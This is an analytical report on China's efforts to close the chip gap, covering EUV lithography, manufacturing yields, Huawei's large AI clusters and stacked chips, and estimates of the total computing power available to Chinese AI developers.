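The EUV lithography machine is the hardest part to copy. ASML and its partners needed about two decades to develop it. A Chinese company has shown a 15-watt EUV light source, compared with 600 watts in ASML's newest production machines. China also has a full prototype machine that produces EUV light, but the prototype had made no chips by August 2026. Chinese DUV machines are further along, and the first reached factories in 2026.

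### Small losses over hundreds of steps

A die works only if every step in its manufacture works. Suppose a chip takes 500 steps and each step succeeds on the same share p of the dies, whatever happened in the other steps. The yield is then

Y = p^500

| Success rate of each step | Yield after 500 steps |
|---|---|
| 99.99% | 95% |
| 99.9% | 61% |
| 99.5% | 8% |
| 99% | 0.7% |

A foundry with a 99.5% yield at each step is only 0.4 percentage points behind one with a 99.9% yield, but it gets about a seventh as many working dies from a wafer.

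A latecomer might be worse at only some steps, though. If it matched the leader in 450 steps and fell to 99.5% in each of the other 50, its overall yield would still be 50%. SMIC is in roughly this position. It has good foreign tools for most steps but has to improvise on the few layers where its competitors use EUV. Replacing all the foreign tools with Chinese ones would be much riskier. If that left half the steps at 99.5%, the overall yield would drop to 22%.

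Manufacturing steps also affect one another, which the formula doesn't account for. For example, the trenches that hold N+3's finest wires are narrower at the bottom than at the top. A little narrowing helps the copper fill a trench without leaving gaps, so the engineers who etch the trenches and those who fill them have to agree on the shape. Ahmad and Wagner found that these trenches narrow much more than those in the two layers above, mainly because the wires are so close together. A factory that replaces an etching machine may therefore have to retune the copper filling, even if the new machine has the same specifications.

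### Inside an EUV machine

An EUV machine sends 60,000 tiny droplets of molten tin through a vacuum every second. One laser pulse flattens each droplet and another turns it into a plasma 40 times hotter than the surface of the sun. The plasma emits light at 13.5 nm, as ASML's *Our business strategy* explains. Almost every material absorbs this light, including air and glass, so the machine needs a vacuum and uses mirrors instead of lenses. The light picks up the pattern from the mask, which is also a mirror, and further mirrors shrink the pattern onto the wafer. Two moving stages carry the mask and the wafer, and must align each new layer with the previous one to within about a nanometre.

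| Part | Task | Main suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Laser | Turns the tin into plasma | Trumpf (Germany) |
| Light source | Fires the droplets and collects the light | Cymer (United States), part of ASML since 2013 |
| Mirrors | Carry the light to the mask and wafer | Zeiss (Germany) |
| Stages | Move and align the mask and wafer | ASML (Netherlands) |
| Masks | Hold the pattern | Hoya and AGC for blanks, Lasertec for inspection tools (all Japan) |
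| Resist | Records the pattern on the wafer | Mostly Japanese firms, including JSR and Tokyo Ohka Kogyo |

The parts of an EUV machine are hard to develop separately because they depend on each other. Even the best EUV mirrors reflect only about 70% of the light, so after ten reflections about 3% is left (0.7^10). If each mirror reflected 65% instead, only 1.3% would be left, and the laser engineers would have to double the power of the source to make up for it.

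The resist, the light-sensitive coating on the wafer, involves a similar trade-off. An EUV photon carries 14 times as much energy as a DUV photon, so the same amount of light energy contains far fewer photons, and random variation in where they land matters more. A more sensitive resist needs less light and lets the machine run faster, but more lines break or merge. The chemists' target for sensitivity depends on the power of the source and on how many defects the foundry can accept.

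A weak light source was by far the main reason that EUV entered production almost a decade later than planned, according to *ASML's road to 1000-watt EUV source power* (van Gerven, 2025). ASML's first prototype EUV system, released in 2010, had a 1-watt source. The company reached 250 watts in 2018, enough to expose 125 wafers an hour and let chipmakers start volume production. Splashes of tin inside the machine also held back production for years, according to heise online's *EUV Lithography*.

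ASML spent more than €6 billion on EUV research over 17 years (ASML, *EUV lithography systems*) and bought Cymer to speed up work on the light source. But it buys about 80% of its materials and parts from other companies, so much of its achievement lies in getting those companies to work together. Laser Focus World's *EUV lithography revisited* counts more than 1,000 suppliers and quotes Peter Leibinger of Trumpf describing his company, Zeiss and ASML as a "virtually merged company", with open books and exchanges of staff. In 2016 ASML also paid about €1 billion for 24.9% of the Zeiss unit that makes the mirrors.

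ASML has kept improving the machine. Its latest production models use 600-watt sources and expose about 220 wafers an hour, according to TechSpot, and the company plans to introduce 1,000-watt sources before 2030.

### Light sources without a machine

A good component can still be useless without the rest of the machine. The Japanese company Gigaphoton developed an EUV light source that reached 330 watts, more than ASML's customers had when they began volume production. Mizoguchi (2025), in *Today and Future of High Power EUV Source for Semiconductor Mass Production*, explains that Gigaphoton had no one to sell it to, because ASML already owned Cymer, a rival source maker, and Japan's lithography companies had withdrawn from EUV. In 2022 Gigaphoton closed the development site and gave the laser to Kyushu University.

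China's newest EUV source is also only one component of a lithography machine. Langdao Silex, a two-year-old start-up with roots in a plasma laboratory at Tsinghua University, exhibited a prototype in Shanghai in October 2026. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* puts its output at over 15 watts and its share of domestic components at 90%. Staff at the exhibition told a Chinese newspaper that mass production was three to five years away, according to EconoTimes' *Langdao Displays EUV Light-Source Prototype in Shanghai*. That estimate, which covers only the source, implies a date between late 2029 and late 2031.

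ASML's best production source is nominally 40 times as powerful as Langdao's 15-watt source. The true gap could be larger, because the source loses some light between the plasma and the point where the beam enters the rest of the machine, and Langdao does not say where it measured the light. If all 15 watts reached that point, a machine with the same mirrors and resist as ASML's in 2018 would expose only seven or eight wafers an hour. An advanced chip needs EUV for a dozen or more layers, each requiring a separate pass through the machine.

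Langdao has probably got the basic physics right. Based on the 1,000-watt laser it lists, its source turns about 1.5% of the laser's power into EUV light, compared with about 1.1% for Gigaphoton's source, whose laser averaged about 30,000 watts. Langdao now needs a far more powerful laser and must keep the source running for much longer than the 100 hours it advertises. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) also identifies power and long-term stability as the main problems.

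Other Chinese groups may have stronger sources. One in Harbin uses an electric discharge as well as a laser, and Chinese media put the source's output at around 100 watts, according to Asia Times. In March 2025 TrendForce reported a social media rumour, still unconfirmed, that a Chinese EUV machine with this kind of source would enter trial production later that year and mass production in 2026.

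### The Shenzhen prototype

China has a complete EUV machine, but a chipmaker could not use it. Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) reported that a secret state project in Shenzhen, coordinated by Huawei, had finished a prototype in early 2025. The prototype fills nearly a whole factory floor, whereas ASML's machine is about the size of a school bus. Two people familiar with the project told Reuters that the prototype produced EUV light but had not yet made working chips. Eight months later, *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) still described it as a prototype that had made no chips.

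The mirrors are the main obstacle. A research institute in Changchun got EUV light into the prototype's optical system, but the team has struggled to obtain optics as good as Zeiss's. Some of the prototype's other parts came from old ASML machines and second-hand markets, and some came from the Japanese companies Nikon and Canon despite export restrictions. Salvaged parts are good enough for building one machine and learning from it, but they are a poor basis for making dozens of identical machines because the supply is small and unpredictable.

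Even after the prototype makes its first chip, it will not be ready for production. A chipmaker needs a machine that prints the same pattern on thousands of wafers a day, for months, with little time lost to repairs. ASML's 2010 prototype could expose wafers, but very slowly, and customers used it to explore the technology. They waited another eight years for a machine fast enough for volume production.

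### Chinese DUV machines reach the factory

China is closer to replacing the immersion DUV machines that SMIC uses today, which print finer patterns by putting a layer of water between the lens and the wafer. In July 2026, The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* reported that a state-backed company in Shanghai had begun making them. The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026) named the company as Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group. The company would make about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, for SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT, according to James's *China begins mass production of homegrown immersion chipmaking machines in major breakthrough* (2026). ASML makes about 130 a year.

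DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reports that Aishengna has delivered its first five machines, which are now in validation. During validation, a chipmaker runs test wafers to check whether a machine is accurate and reliable enough for its production lines. These machines are past the prototype stage but not yet proven in production.

They also face an easier test than SMIC's most advanced processes would pose, because an immersion machine can print 28 nm-class patterns in a single exposure, while N+3's multi-patterning requires much more precise alignment. *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV* (James, 2026) gives 2038 as the date by which China would have a viable machine for 7 nm chips. The same article puts Chinese suppliers' share of the immersion resist market at under 1%, so a factory with Chinese machines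 would still need foreign resist.

In June 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicted that China would have immersion DUV on a commercial scale in the mid-2030s, and the news does not yet prove it wrong. Five machines in validation do not amount to commercial-scale production, and ASML still has 98.7% of the market. ChinaTechNews.com's *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026) nevertheless presents the start of production, a month after the prediction, as a blow to the forecast, and ASML's shares fell by more than 7%. If Aishengna delivers 20 more machines in 2027 and chipmakers use them for ordinary production, the forecast will look far too pessimistic.

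China's lithography tools lag well behind its other chipmaking tools. The profits of the Chinese toolmaker Naura show that Chinese factories buy domestic etching and deposition tools in large numbers. James also reports that Chinese toolmakers now outsell the American company KLA in etching and deposition, but this is weaker evidence because KLA mainly sells inspection equipment. Etching machines are also easier to introduce gradually than lithography machines. A factory can try one on an undemanding layer, alongside its foreign machines, and move it to harder layers as it improves.

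### What buying the machines leaves out

A chipmaker that buys or copies a machine still lacks much of the knowledge needed to run it well. Some of it is tacit, meaning engineers learned it through practice and never fully wrote it down. The Shenzhen project got this knowledge by hiring people. Reuters' sources said that reverse-engineering ASML's machines would have been nearly impossible without the project's former ASML engineers. A wider recruitment drive that began in 2019 offered chip experts abroad signing bonuses starting at 3 to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000). The project also has about 100 recent graduates taking lithography components apart and putting them back together, while a camera above each desk records the work.

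Hiring from ASML has limits because other companies hold much of the knowledge. An engineer who spent years on ASML's light source may know little about how Zeiss polishes and coats a mirror. This may be one reason the prototype can generate light but still lacks good enough optics.

Machines also need constant attention. ASML has engineers at its customers' factories day and night. Each shift hands over a report on the past 12 hours' problems. Local teams solve about 95% of them, and specialists elsewhere take on the rest, drawing on what ASML has learned from every other factory. Aishengna cannot yet draw on that kind of experience. If a certain fault hit each machine once every ten years, a company with five machines in use would see it about once every two years. A company with 130 would see it 13 times a year and have a much better chance of finding the cause.

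Foundries learn in a similar way. Engineers raise yields by tracing failed dies back to the step that ruined them, so a foundry learns faster when it makes more wafers. Having many demanding customers also helps, because each new design stresses different parts of the process. Huawei used to be one of these customers for TSMC. According to Ahmad and Wagner, it was the only customer for TSMC's first EUV process, N7+, and one of the first two on N5, along with Apple. Huawei is now a demanding customer for SMIC, but SMIC still has far fewer customers for its advanced processes than TSMC, which works with Apple, Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm.

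### Design software and the single cell library

Foundries and chip designers also have to adjust the process and the circuit layout to suit each other. For example, both N+3 and TSMC's N6 save space by leaving a gap of one gate's width between neighbouring cells, where older processes left two. With the narrower gap, a transistor's behaviour depends more on what is next to it. The foundry has to measure this effect on test chips and include it in the technical data that designers' software uses to predict how fast the circuit will run. If the data are wrong, the finished chip can be too slow even if every step in the factory went well.

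The Kirin 9030 provides some evidence that China is weaker here. The teardown turned up only one library, or set, of standard cells, and none of the larger, faster cells that TSMC offers on N6. Ahmad and Wagner attribute this to SMIC's small number of customers and to the limits of China's design software. This makes sense, because a foundry has to design, test and model every cell in a library, and the cost is easier to justify when many customers will use them. One phone chip cannot prove that SMIC has no faster cells, but Huawei would have had good reason to use them in its fastest core.

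The leading suppliers of chip design software, above all Synopsys and Cadence, are American, and they work with TSMC on each new process before it enters production. Huawei cannot buy their tools because it is on a US trade blacklist. The United States has also restricted software for advanced chips since 2022. In 2025 it imposed much broader limits on sales to China, then lifted them less than two months later as part of a trade deal involving rare earths.

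Huawei, SMIC and Chinese universities have developed their own design tools, and Huawei has used them to release several phone chips on N+2 and N+3. So the software gap has not stopped China from designing advanced chips. It probably makes the chips slower or less efficient than the process would allow, though it is hard to tell how much of the shortfall comes from software.

### Solar panels, batteries and telecoms

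In three other industries, China started far behind and took the lead within a few decades. It makes more than 80% of the world's solar panels, its companies CATL and BYD are the largest makers of electric-car batteries, and Huawei sells more telecoms network equipment than anyone else. Perhaps China will do the same in chips.

Solar panels are the weakest comparison to leading-edge chips. Chinese companies could buy complete production lines from Europe and the United States, then make them cheaper and build more of them. Making a solar cell also takes only about a dozen main steps. If each step succeeded 99.5% of the time, 94% of the cells would work, compared with 8% of the dies in a 500-step chip process. A slightly flawed solar cell still produces electricity, so the maker can sell it at a discount, while a single defect can make a die worthless.

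Batteries are harder to make well, but there too Chinese companies could buy foreign equipment while they learned. Customers for both products care a great deal about price, and large-scale production brings prices down. Price matters in AI chips as well, but an older chip needs more electricity and space for the same work, so a low price makes up for only part of the difference. Chinese chipmakers also have less access to foreign equipment than battery makers had, since no customer in China has ever been able to buy an EUV machine.

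Telecoms is the best comparison. A mobile network combines radio, optics, chips and software, and Huawei learned to make all of them work together. It relied on international standards that any company could read and on chips that TSMC made for it until 2020. Huawei's success is therefore good evidence that Chinese companies can design and integrate very complex systems, but weaker evidence that they can do without the foreign suppliers of the most difficult parts.

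The comparison with solar and batteries does hold for parts of the chip industry where Chinese companies could buy good tools and make a standard product, such as older logic chips and ordinary DRAM. It may also hold for EUV in one respect, which is that China can keep going where a private company would stop. Gigaphoton gave up because it had no customer, but a Chinese company with a good EUV source would have a state-backed buyer. Willingness to spend for decades makes success more likely, but the mirrors are still just as hard to produce. Nikon and Canon abandoned EUV even though they were experienced makers of DUV machines and had free access to Western suppliers.

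### When China might have EUV

Forecasts for Chinese EUV differ by about a decade, partly because they are about different events.

| Date | Who, and when | What would happen | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | Government target, reported by Reuters in December 2025 | Working chips from the Shenzhen prototype | The prototype already produces EUV light |
| 2030 | People close to the project, same report | Working chips from the Shenzhen prototype | The optics need more work |
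| 2029–2031 | Langdao's exhibition staff, October 2026 | Mass production of a light source | A prototype source already runs |
| After 2036 | Experts cited by Jo, October 2026 | A viable EUV machine | Output is far below commercial needs |

*China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) also reports why some South Korean specialists distrust Chinese announcements. Kim Hyung-joon, an emeritus professor at Seoul National University, said state-backed projects need to show results and can use prototypes to attract money. Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University suggested China may want to persuade the United States that its export controls are pointless. He said China had announced a DUV machine a few years earlier, but he had yet to hear of anyone using it in mass production.

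ASML's own forecasts need similar caution, because its investors want to hear that its lead is safe. Chief executive Christophe Fouquet told investors in April 2025 that making some EUV light is always possible but that China would need many years to build a machine, according to UNN's *China reports breakthrough in EUV for chip manufacturing*. He has also said the export ban would leave China's chip industry 10 to 15 years behind.

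ASML's history provides a rough check on these dates. ASML took eight years to get from its first prototype system in 2010 to a source strong enough for volume production. The Shenzhen prototype was ready in early 2025, so the same interval would end in 2033. ASML also told Reuters that it had built its first working prototype in 2001, 18 years before the first commercial chips. Counting 18 years from the Shenzhen prototype would give 2043.

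China could be faster than ASML because it knows which approach works and can study finished machines. Jeff Koch, a SemiAnalysis analyst who used to work at ASML, told Reuters that Chinese EUV was certainly feasible and that only the timing was in doubt. AI may also speed up the work, since ASML expects neural networks to cut one simulation of a light-source component from 24 hours to seconds, and Chinese engineers can use similar methods. But China has to develop its own versions of Zeiss, Trumpf and Cymer, the suppliers ASML relied on. SMIC would then have to learn to use EUV in production, which it has never done. China could plausibly make a few working chips by about 2030, but volume production before the mid-2030s would require it to move faster than ASML did, with weaker suppliers.

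The Chinese government might accept a much slower machine than TSMC would. With a 100-watt source, and mirrors and resist like those ASML had in 2018, a machine would expose about 50 wafers an hour, less than a quarter of the rate of ASML's newest models. The chips would be expensive, but a government that badly wanted them could pay for more machines. It could not compromise on mirror quality or alignment, because a machine that prints blurred or misplaced patterns produces no working chips.

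## Can stacked chips and larger clusters make up for an older process?

Stacked chips and larger clusters can partly make up for an older process. By linking 384 Ascend chips, Huawei can already put more computing power behind one model than Nvidia's Blackwell rack does. But linking chips doesn't increase the supply, and Huawei produces less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia. Stacking logic dies could roughly double the circuitry in an Ascend chip from about 2030, two years after Nvidia is expected to stack its own, denser dies.

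Huawei's Eric Xu concedes that a single Ascend lags Nvidia's chips but says large linked systems make the company competitive, according to Yicai Global's *China's Huawei to Debut Flagship Supernode at WAIC*. Charlie Chan, a Morgan Stanley analyst quoted by The Straits Times, thinks such methods are narrowing the effective gap. Huawei calls its approach tau scaling, where tau is the time a system takes to move and process data. Because SMIC can't shrink transistors as fast as TSMC, Huawei tries to cut delays in the wires inside each chip and the links between chips.

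### How the chips connect

Chips that share a model must exchange results constantly. Each company connects a set number of chips with its fastest links, in a group called a scale-up domain. The table shows how fast each chip can send data within its domain.

| System | Chips | Rate per chip | Can all chips send at full rate to any other? | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Blackwell rack | 72 | 0.9 TB/s | yes | shipping |
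| Nvidia Rubin rack | 72 | 1.8 TB/s | yes | second half of 2026 |
| Huawei CloudMatrix 384 | 384 | 0.4 TB/s | yes | shipping |
| Huawei Atlas 950 SuperPoD | 8,192 | 1 TB/s | no | planned for late 2026 |

A Blackwell chip's bandwidth drops to 0.1 TB/s outside its 72-chip rack. CloudMatrix is slower within a rack but keeps its 0.4 TB/s across all 384 chips, which is an advantage for work that needs more than 72 chips.

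*Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) describes the network. Twelve racks hold 48 servers with eight Ascend chips each, and four more racks hold switches. Every server has a link to every switch chip in those four racks. Huawei reports that bandwidth between chips in different servers is less than 3% lower than bandwidth within one server. But each switch chip has 48 ports, one per server, so this design cannot connect more than 384 Ascend chips.

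Huawei builds larger clusters as a hierarchy. The SuperPoD puts 64 chips in a rack, joins 16 racks into a group of 1,024, and connects eight groups through another layer of switches. *UB-Mesh* (Liao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) explains the principle of giving nearby chips many direct links and distant ones few. If a rack's 64 chips form an eight-by-eight grid, with direct links along each row and column, each chip needs 14 links instead of 63 and can reach any other in at most two hops.

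Distant chips share links, so the SuperPoD's 1 TB/s is only the rate at which a chip can put data into the network. If the links leaving each group could carry a quarter of what its chips can send, each chip would get 0.25 TB/s when all of them sent data to another group at once. Epoch AI points out that Huawei doesn't publish the bandwidth between distant parts of the system, so the real ratio is unknown. Nvidia could also build a domain of thousands of chips this way, but it has less reason to because its chips are stronger. It plans a 576-chip domain for 2028.

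Xu said the SuperPoD would have 56.8 times as many chips as Nvidia's NVL144 and 6.7 times the computing power. The 144 in NVL144, an early name for the Rubin rack, is the number of dies. Counting packages instead, the SuperPoD would have 114 times as many chips. It would fill 160 cabinets and 1,000 square metres. Seven Rubin racks would match its peak computing power but have about a third of its memory bandwidth.

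### Which workloads suit a hierarchy

A network that concentrates bandwidth between neighbouring chips suits training fairly well. In a large Huawei model that Liao and colleagues analysed, about 97% of the traffic came from splitting individual layers and long texts across chips, which usually involves small groups of neighbours. Only 1.3% came from combining the results of groups that train on different data, the traffic that usually travels furthest. Liao and colleagues report that their network performs within 7% of one that gives every chip full bandwidth, with 98% fewer large switches. This requires software that places each part of the job on the right chips.

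Large domains also help run mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to only a few of their many small sub-networks, called experts. Huawei spread DeepSeek-R1 over 320 dies of a CloudMatrix, one expert per die, so each die had little to store and read. The messages between experts are small, so narrow links matter less. But a token may need experts anywhere in the system, and in a SuperPoD the resulting traffic could crowd the shared links.

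In Huawei's test, each chip produced 1,943 tokens per second when the system had 50 milliseconds to produce each user's next token. With a limit of 15 milliseconds, the figure fell to 538. Huawei says its chips produced more tokens per unit of peak speed than Nvidia's H100 and H800 did in other published results. This means the software kept the chips busy, not that the chips were faster than Nvidia's. Huawei ran the test itself, on a system without the SuperPoD's shared links. Epoch AI thinks there isn't enough evidence from real use to conclude that larger systems make up for the chips' weakness.

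Huawei expects the SuperPoD to train models 17 times as fast as its 384-chip predecessor with 21 times as many chips, so each chip would contribute about 20% less. The cause may be the network or the Ascend 950's smaller dies.

### Failures and electricity

Copper cables can link two cabinets at most, so a larger system needs optical links, which fail more often. Liao and colleagues note that if each link in a 100,000-chip cluster fails once in five years on average, the cluster has a link failure more than once every 30 minutes. Their design includes a spare chip in each rack and reroutes data around broken links.

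Huawei's planned 4,096-chip system for the Ascend 960 would have needed 40,000 conventional optical modules, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026). If each module failed once every five years, the system would have a module failure about every 66 minutes. Huawei claims to have made optical links 100 times as reliable, which would lengthen that to four and a half days. The new system replaces the modules with 5,500 larger optical units and saves over 550 kilowatts, or 134 watts per chip, which shows how much electricity the links alone can use.

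IEEE ComSoc, an engineering society, says the SuperPoD design has two shortcomings, its weaker chips and its power consumption. CloudMatrix needs over twice as much power per operation as a Blackwell rack. Provincial electricity discounts can cancel out most of the extra running cost, but the province then pays it.

China has plenty of electricity for the chips it can make. Huawei's 1.5 million chips from 2026 would need 3 gigawatts if each used 2 kilowatts, including networking and cooling. Running all year, they would use about 26 terawatt-hours, or 0.3% of the roughly 10,000 terawatt-hours China consumes annually. Matching Nvidia's 2026 output would take about 39 million such chips and 7% of China's electricity. That would be a heavy load, but China is much closer to being able to power that many chips than Huawei is to making them.

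### Has the SuperPoD shipped?

Huawei has probably built smaller versions of the Atlas 950 SuperPoD. Xu promised the 8,192-chip system for the fourth quarter of 2026, but the version Huawei presented in July had 1,024 chips, according to Jin (2026), in *Представлен суперкомпьютер Huawei Atlas 950 SuperPoD с 256 ТБ памяти*. The article's headline calls it several times as fast as Nvidia's Rubin rack, the NVL144, but 1,024 Ascend 950 chips have a slightly lower peak arithmetic speed than one of those racks.

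In September Huawei announced that Ascend 950 supernodes were in commercial use, but did not give their size. Its cloud service for Ascend 950 clusters was to open in China on 30 September and abroad on 30 November, according to TechNode's *Huawei sets commercial launch dates for Ascend 950 AI cluster cloud service* (2026). *Huawei shakes up AI with new server architecture* (Gibson, 2026) reports that in late October a Huawei engineer in South Africa still expected the Atlas AI system to launch towards the end of the year.

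The first cluster built with the 950DT, the chip meant for the SuperPoD, began operating in mid-November, according to ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026). It cost 1 billion yuan ($150 million). At Epoch AI's assumed price of $20,000 per chip, that would buy at most 7,500 chips, fewer than the 8,192 in a full SuperPoD. None of these reports describes a full SuperPoD in a customer's data centre.

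Huawei may also be moving towards smaller systems. In 2025 Xu planned to use 15,488 chips in the Ascend 960 system, but the version Huawei showed in September 2026 had just over a quarter as many. It would still match the peak speed of the 8,192-chip Ascend 950 SuperPoD, because each 960 is twice as fast as a 950.

### How LogicFolding works

Long wires slow a chip down. Designers add buffers along them to strengthen the signal, but the buffers take up space and use power. LogicFolding splits a block of logic between two dies and bonds them face to face, so some signals can take a short vertical connection instead of crossing the die. A chip can run only as fast as its slowest path, so shortening a few critical paths can speed up the whole chip.

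The two dies need far more connections than the solder bumps in an HBM stack can provide. In hybrid bonding, the manufacturer polishes both surfaces flat, aligns them precisely and joins their copper pads without solder. The pads can sit much closer together than solder bumps can, and halving the distance between them quadruples the number that fit in the same area.

Stacking could also bring in data faster. Today, data enters a logic die through its edges. If each side of the die doubles in length, its area and computing power quadruple but its total edge length only doubles, so each arithmetic unit gets half as much data. Adding a second logic layer also reduces the data available to each unit, because computing power rises while the edge length stays the same. Huawei proposes bonding memory directly above or below the logic, so that data can enter through the whole face of the die.

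Huawei reports that its first folded phone chip, the Kirin 9050 Pro, has 54% more transistors per square millimetre than its predecessor, uses 41% less power and has a 13% higher peak clock speed. Epoch AI notes that the power and speed gains come from different settings. The higher clock speed requires 1.1 volts, but Huawei measured the power saving at 0.9 volts instead of 1.1 and at 2.5 GHz instead of 2.75. Those lower settings alone would cut power by 39%. The achievement is that the new chip does the same work at the lower settings, and both the folding and the core's design may have contributed.

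It's also unclear how much logic Huawei has folded, since the second die holds much of the chip's cache memory. AMD already sells processors with cache stacked on or under the main die, which is simpler than splitting the logic between dies.

### Why an AI chip is harder to fold

A stack works only if both of its dies work, so the low yield of large dies is a bigger problem for stacked chips. The table applies the earlier yield formula and uses Epoch AI's assumption that 70% of phone dies work.

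| Area of each die | Working dies | Working two-die stacks |
|---|---|---|
| 137 mm² (phone chip) | 70% | 49% |
| 400 mm² (Ascend 950 logic die) | 35% | 12% |
| 800 mm² (near the maximum) | 12% | 1–2% |

These figures leave out bonding failures and assume that the manufacturer bonds whole wafers, including the defective dies. It could instead test the dies first and bond only the good ones. Huawei could also split a 400 mm² circuit into two 200 mm² layers. The yield would stay at 35% because the total area is the same, but the chip would have no more transistors than before.

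Heat is another problem. A phone chip draws about 10 watts, or 0.07 watts per square millimetre. An AI chip that drew 600 watts through 800 square millimetres of logic would produce ten times as much heat per square millimetre. Stacking two such layers would double that, and one layer would have to shed its heat through the other. Larger stacks are also harder to align, power and test, and they warp more easily.

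Huawei therefore plans to use folding in several generations of phone chips first. Phones sell in the tens of millions, which gives Huawei's manufacturing partners plenty of practice. On the road map, the first Ascend chip with folding is the 990, in 2030, after the 950, 960, 970 and 980 without it. Software for designing folded circuits is also at an early stage. According to Ahmad and Wagner, researchers at Peking University have only recently announced a prototype layout tool.

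### Density per footprint

Huawei says that by 2031 its chips will be as dense as those made on a 1.4 nm process. The claim is misleading because Huawei counts every layer of transistors and uses a more generous formula than the foundries do, as it did in its density figure for the 9050 Pro. Ahmad and Wagner correct for the difference in formula but still count every layer.

| Year | Huawei's figure (MTr/mm²) | With the usual formula |
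|---|---|---|
| 2025, one layer | 155 | 113 |
| 2030 | 292 | 215 |
| 2031 | 400 | 295 |

The 2030 figure requires no improvement in the process, since two full layers of SMIC's N+3 would reach 227. For 2031, two layers of N+4 would reach 276, which is slightly too few, so Huawei would need a third layer or a denser process, possibly with some EUV.

The same method gives a combined density of 460 for AMD's MI450X in 2026, 56% more than Huawei's target for 2031. The AMD figure is theoretical too, because it treats both dies as full of logic. But it shows that Huawei's rivals can also raise density by stacking. Nvidia's Feynman, expected in 2028, will reportedly stack dies made on TSMC's A16 process, for a combined density of over 500.

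### The tools for bonding

Chinese companies can still buy most of the equipment for two-layer stacks. As of September 2026, Epoch AI listed these tools as outside export controls:

- machines that bond whole wafers, from EV Group in Austria
- machines that bond individual dies to a wafer, from Besi in the Netherlands and Applied Materials in the United States
- equipment for aligning wafers and holding them while they are thinned
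- tools that cut wafers into dies and inspect the bonds.

The controls are stricter for the copper connections that run through the silicon. They cover the machines that fill the holes with copper and some of the machines that etch the holes. These connections become more important with three or more layers, because two dies can be joined face to face, but a third has to connect through the back of another die.

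Besi's sales suggest that Chinese firms are buying hybrid bonding machines. Besi made 45% of its sales in China in the last quarter of 2025, up from roughly 27% in the first six months of that year, though not all of those sales were for hybrid bonding. China also has experience with the technique through YMTC, which uses it in flash memory, but flash runs cooler than logic and tolerates more defects. Naura, a Chinese toolmaker, unveiled a hybrid bonding machine in March 2026.

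### How much of the gap could close

Epoch AI expects Feynman in 2028 to have nearly four times as many transistors per unit of footprint as an unfolded Ascend. If the Ascend 990 reached the 215 MTr/mm² planned for phone chips in 2030, the ratio would fall to a little over two. Folding would then offset Nvidia's gain from stacking but not its more advanced manufacturing process.

Folding could also help with the shortage of HBM by adding computing power to each chip without adding memory. In Epoch AI's model for 2028, Nvidia produces about 100 times as much computing power as Huawei could with Chinese HBM. Doubling the computing power per gigabyte of HBM would cut that to about 50 times. But SMIC would have to supply more working dies for each chip, and tasks limited by memory bandwidth would gain little unless Huawei stacked memory on the logic as well. Huawei won't have a folded Ascend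 until 2030, when Nvidia may already be shipping Feynman's successor.

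## How much computing power do Chinese developers have in all, and does the shortage show in their models?

Chinese developers can use AI chips equal to about 4.6 million H100s, roughly four times what China makes in a year. Nearly half of that computing power comes from chips that are smuggled or rented abroad. By most estimates, the United States has six to nine times as much computing power, yet the best Chinese models trail the best American ones by only about six to nine months. The shortage probably has less effect on the quality of the best Chinese models than on how many experiments and AI agents Chinese developers can run and how many users they can serve.

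### Adding up the channels

IFP expects Chinese developers to have computing power equal to 8.8 million H100s in 2027, with American-designed chips providing about 65% of it. The total includes Chinese chips, legal imports, smuggled chips and foreign cloud services. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) summarises the IFP study.

A rough breakdown pieced together from several estimates comes to nearly the same total.

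| Channel | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Chinese chips and legal imports, to the end of 2025 | 1.2 million |
| Chinese chips made in 2026 | 1.1 million |
| Licensed Nvidia H200s | 40,000 |
| Smuggled chips, to the end of 2025 | 660,000 |
| Smuggled chips, 2026 | up to 620,000 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1 million |
| Total | about 4.6 million |

The figures up to the end of 2025 follow from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). The H200 count is an estimate from Grunewald's *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (2026), and the rental figure is IFP's. The close match with IFP's total is partly luck, because the smuggling estimate alone could be off by several hundred thousand in either direction. The estimates also draw on much of the same evidence.

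In the table, smuggled and rented chips make up 49% of the total, and Grunewald also puts them at almost half. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* similarly estimates that if the United States shut off smuggling and unregulated renting and withdrew its H200 licences, its lead in computing power in 2027 would be 12-fold instead of six-fold.

China's chip output is therefore a poor guide to how much computing power its developers can use. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) puts Huawei's 2026 output at about a twenty-fifth of Nvidia's. The gap in usable computing power between American and Chinese developers is much smaller. Freedom Frequency's *America and China* puts it at about seven-fold, and *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) at nine-fold. IFP's figure is 16-fold, but it covers only training. If the seven-fold and 16-fold figures are both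 right, American developers devote more than twice as large a share of their computing power to training as Chinese developers do.

A lack of data centres is not the main constraint on China's computing power. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) reports that China has over 24 gigawatts of data-centre capacity and the United States has 56, only 2.3 times as much, although these figures include data centres that do no AI work.

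### H20s and the missing H200s

Much of the older equipment in Chinese data centres is Nvidia's. *Nvidia China Chip Controls Undermined by Smuggling* (Mills, 2026) puts Nvidia's share of China's AI server market at roughly 95% in 2022 and 55% in 2025.

The H20 was China's largest recent legal chip import. According to Epoch AI, China bought almost $18 billion worth between the chip's introduction in 2024 and the US ban in April 2025. Together, these chips have the peak arithmetic speed of only 220,000 H100s. An H20 has about 15% of an H100's 8-bit speed, which implies that China bought about 1.5 million of them. Each has more memory bandwidth than an H100, so together they are far more useful for producing text than 220,000 H100s.

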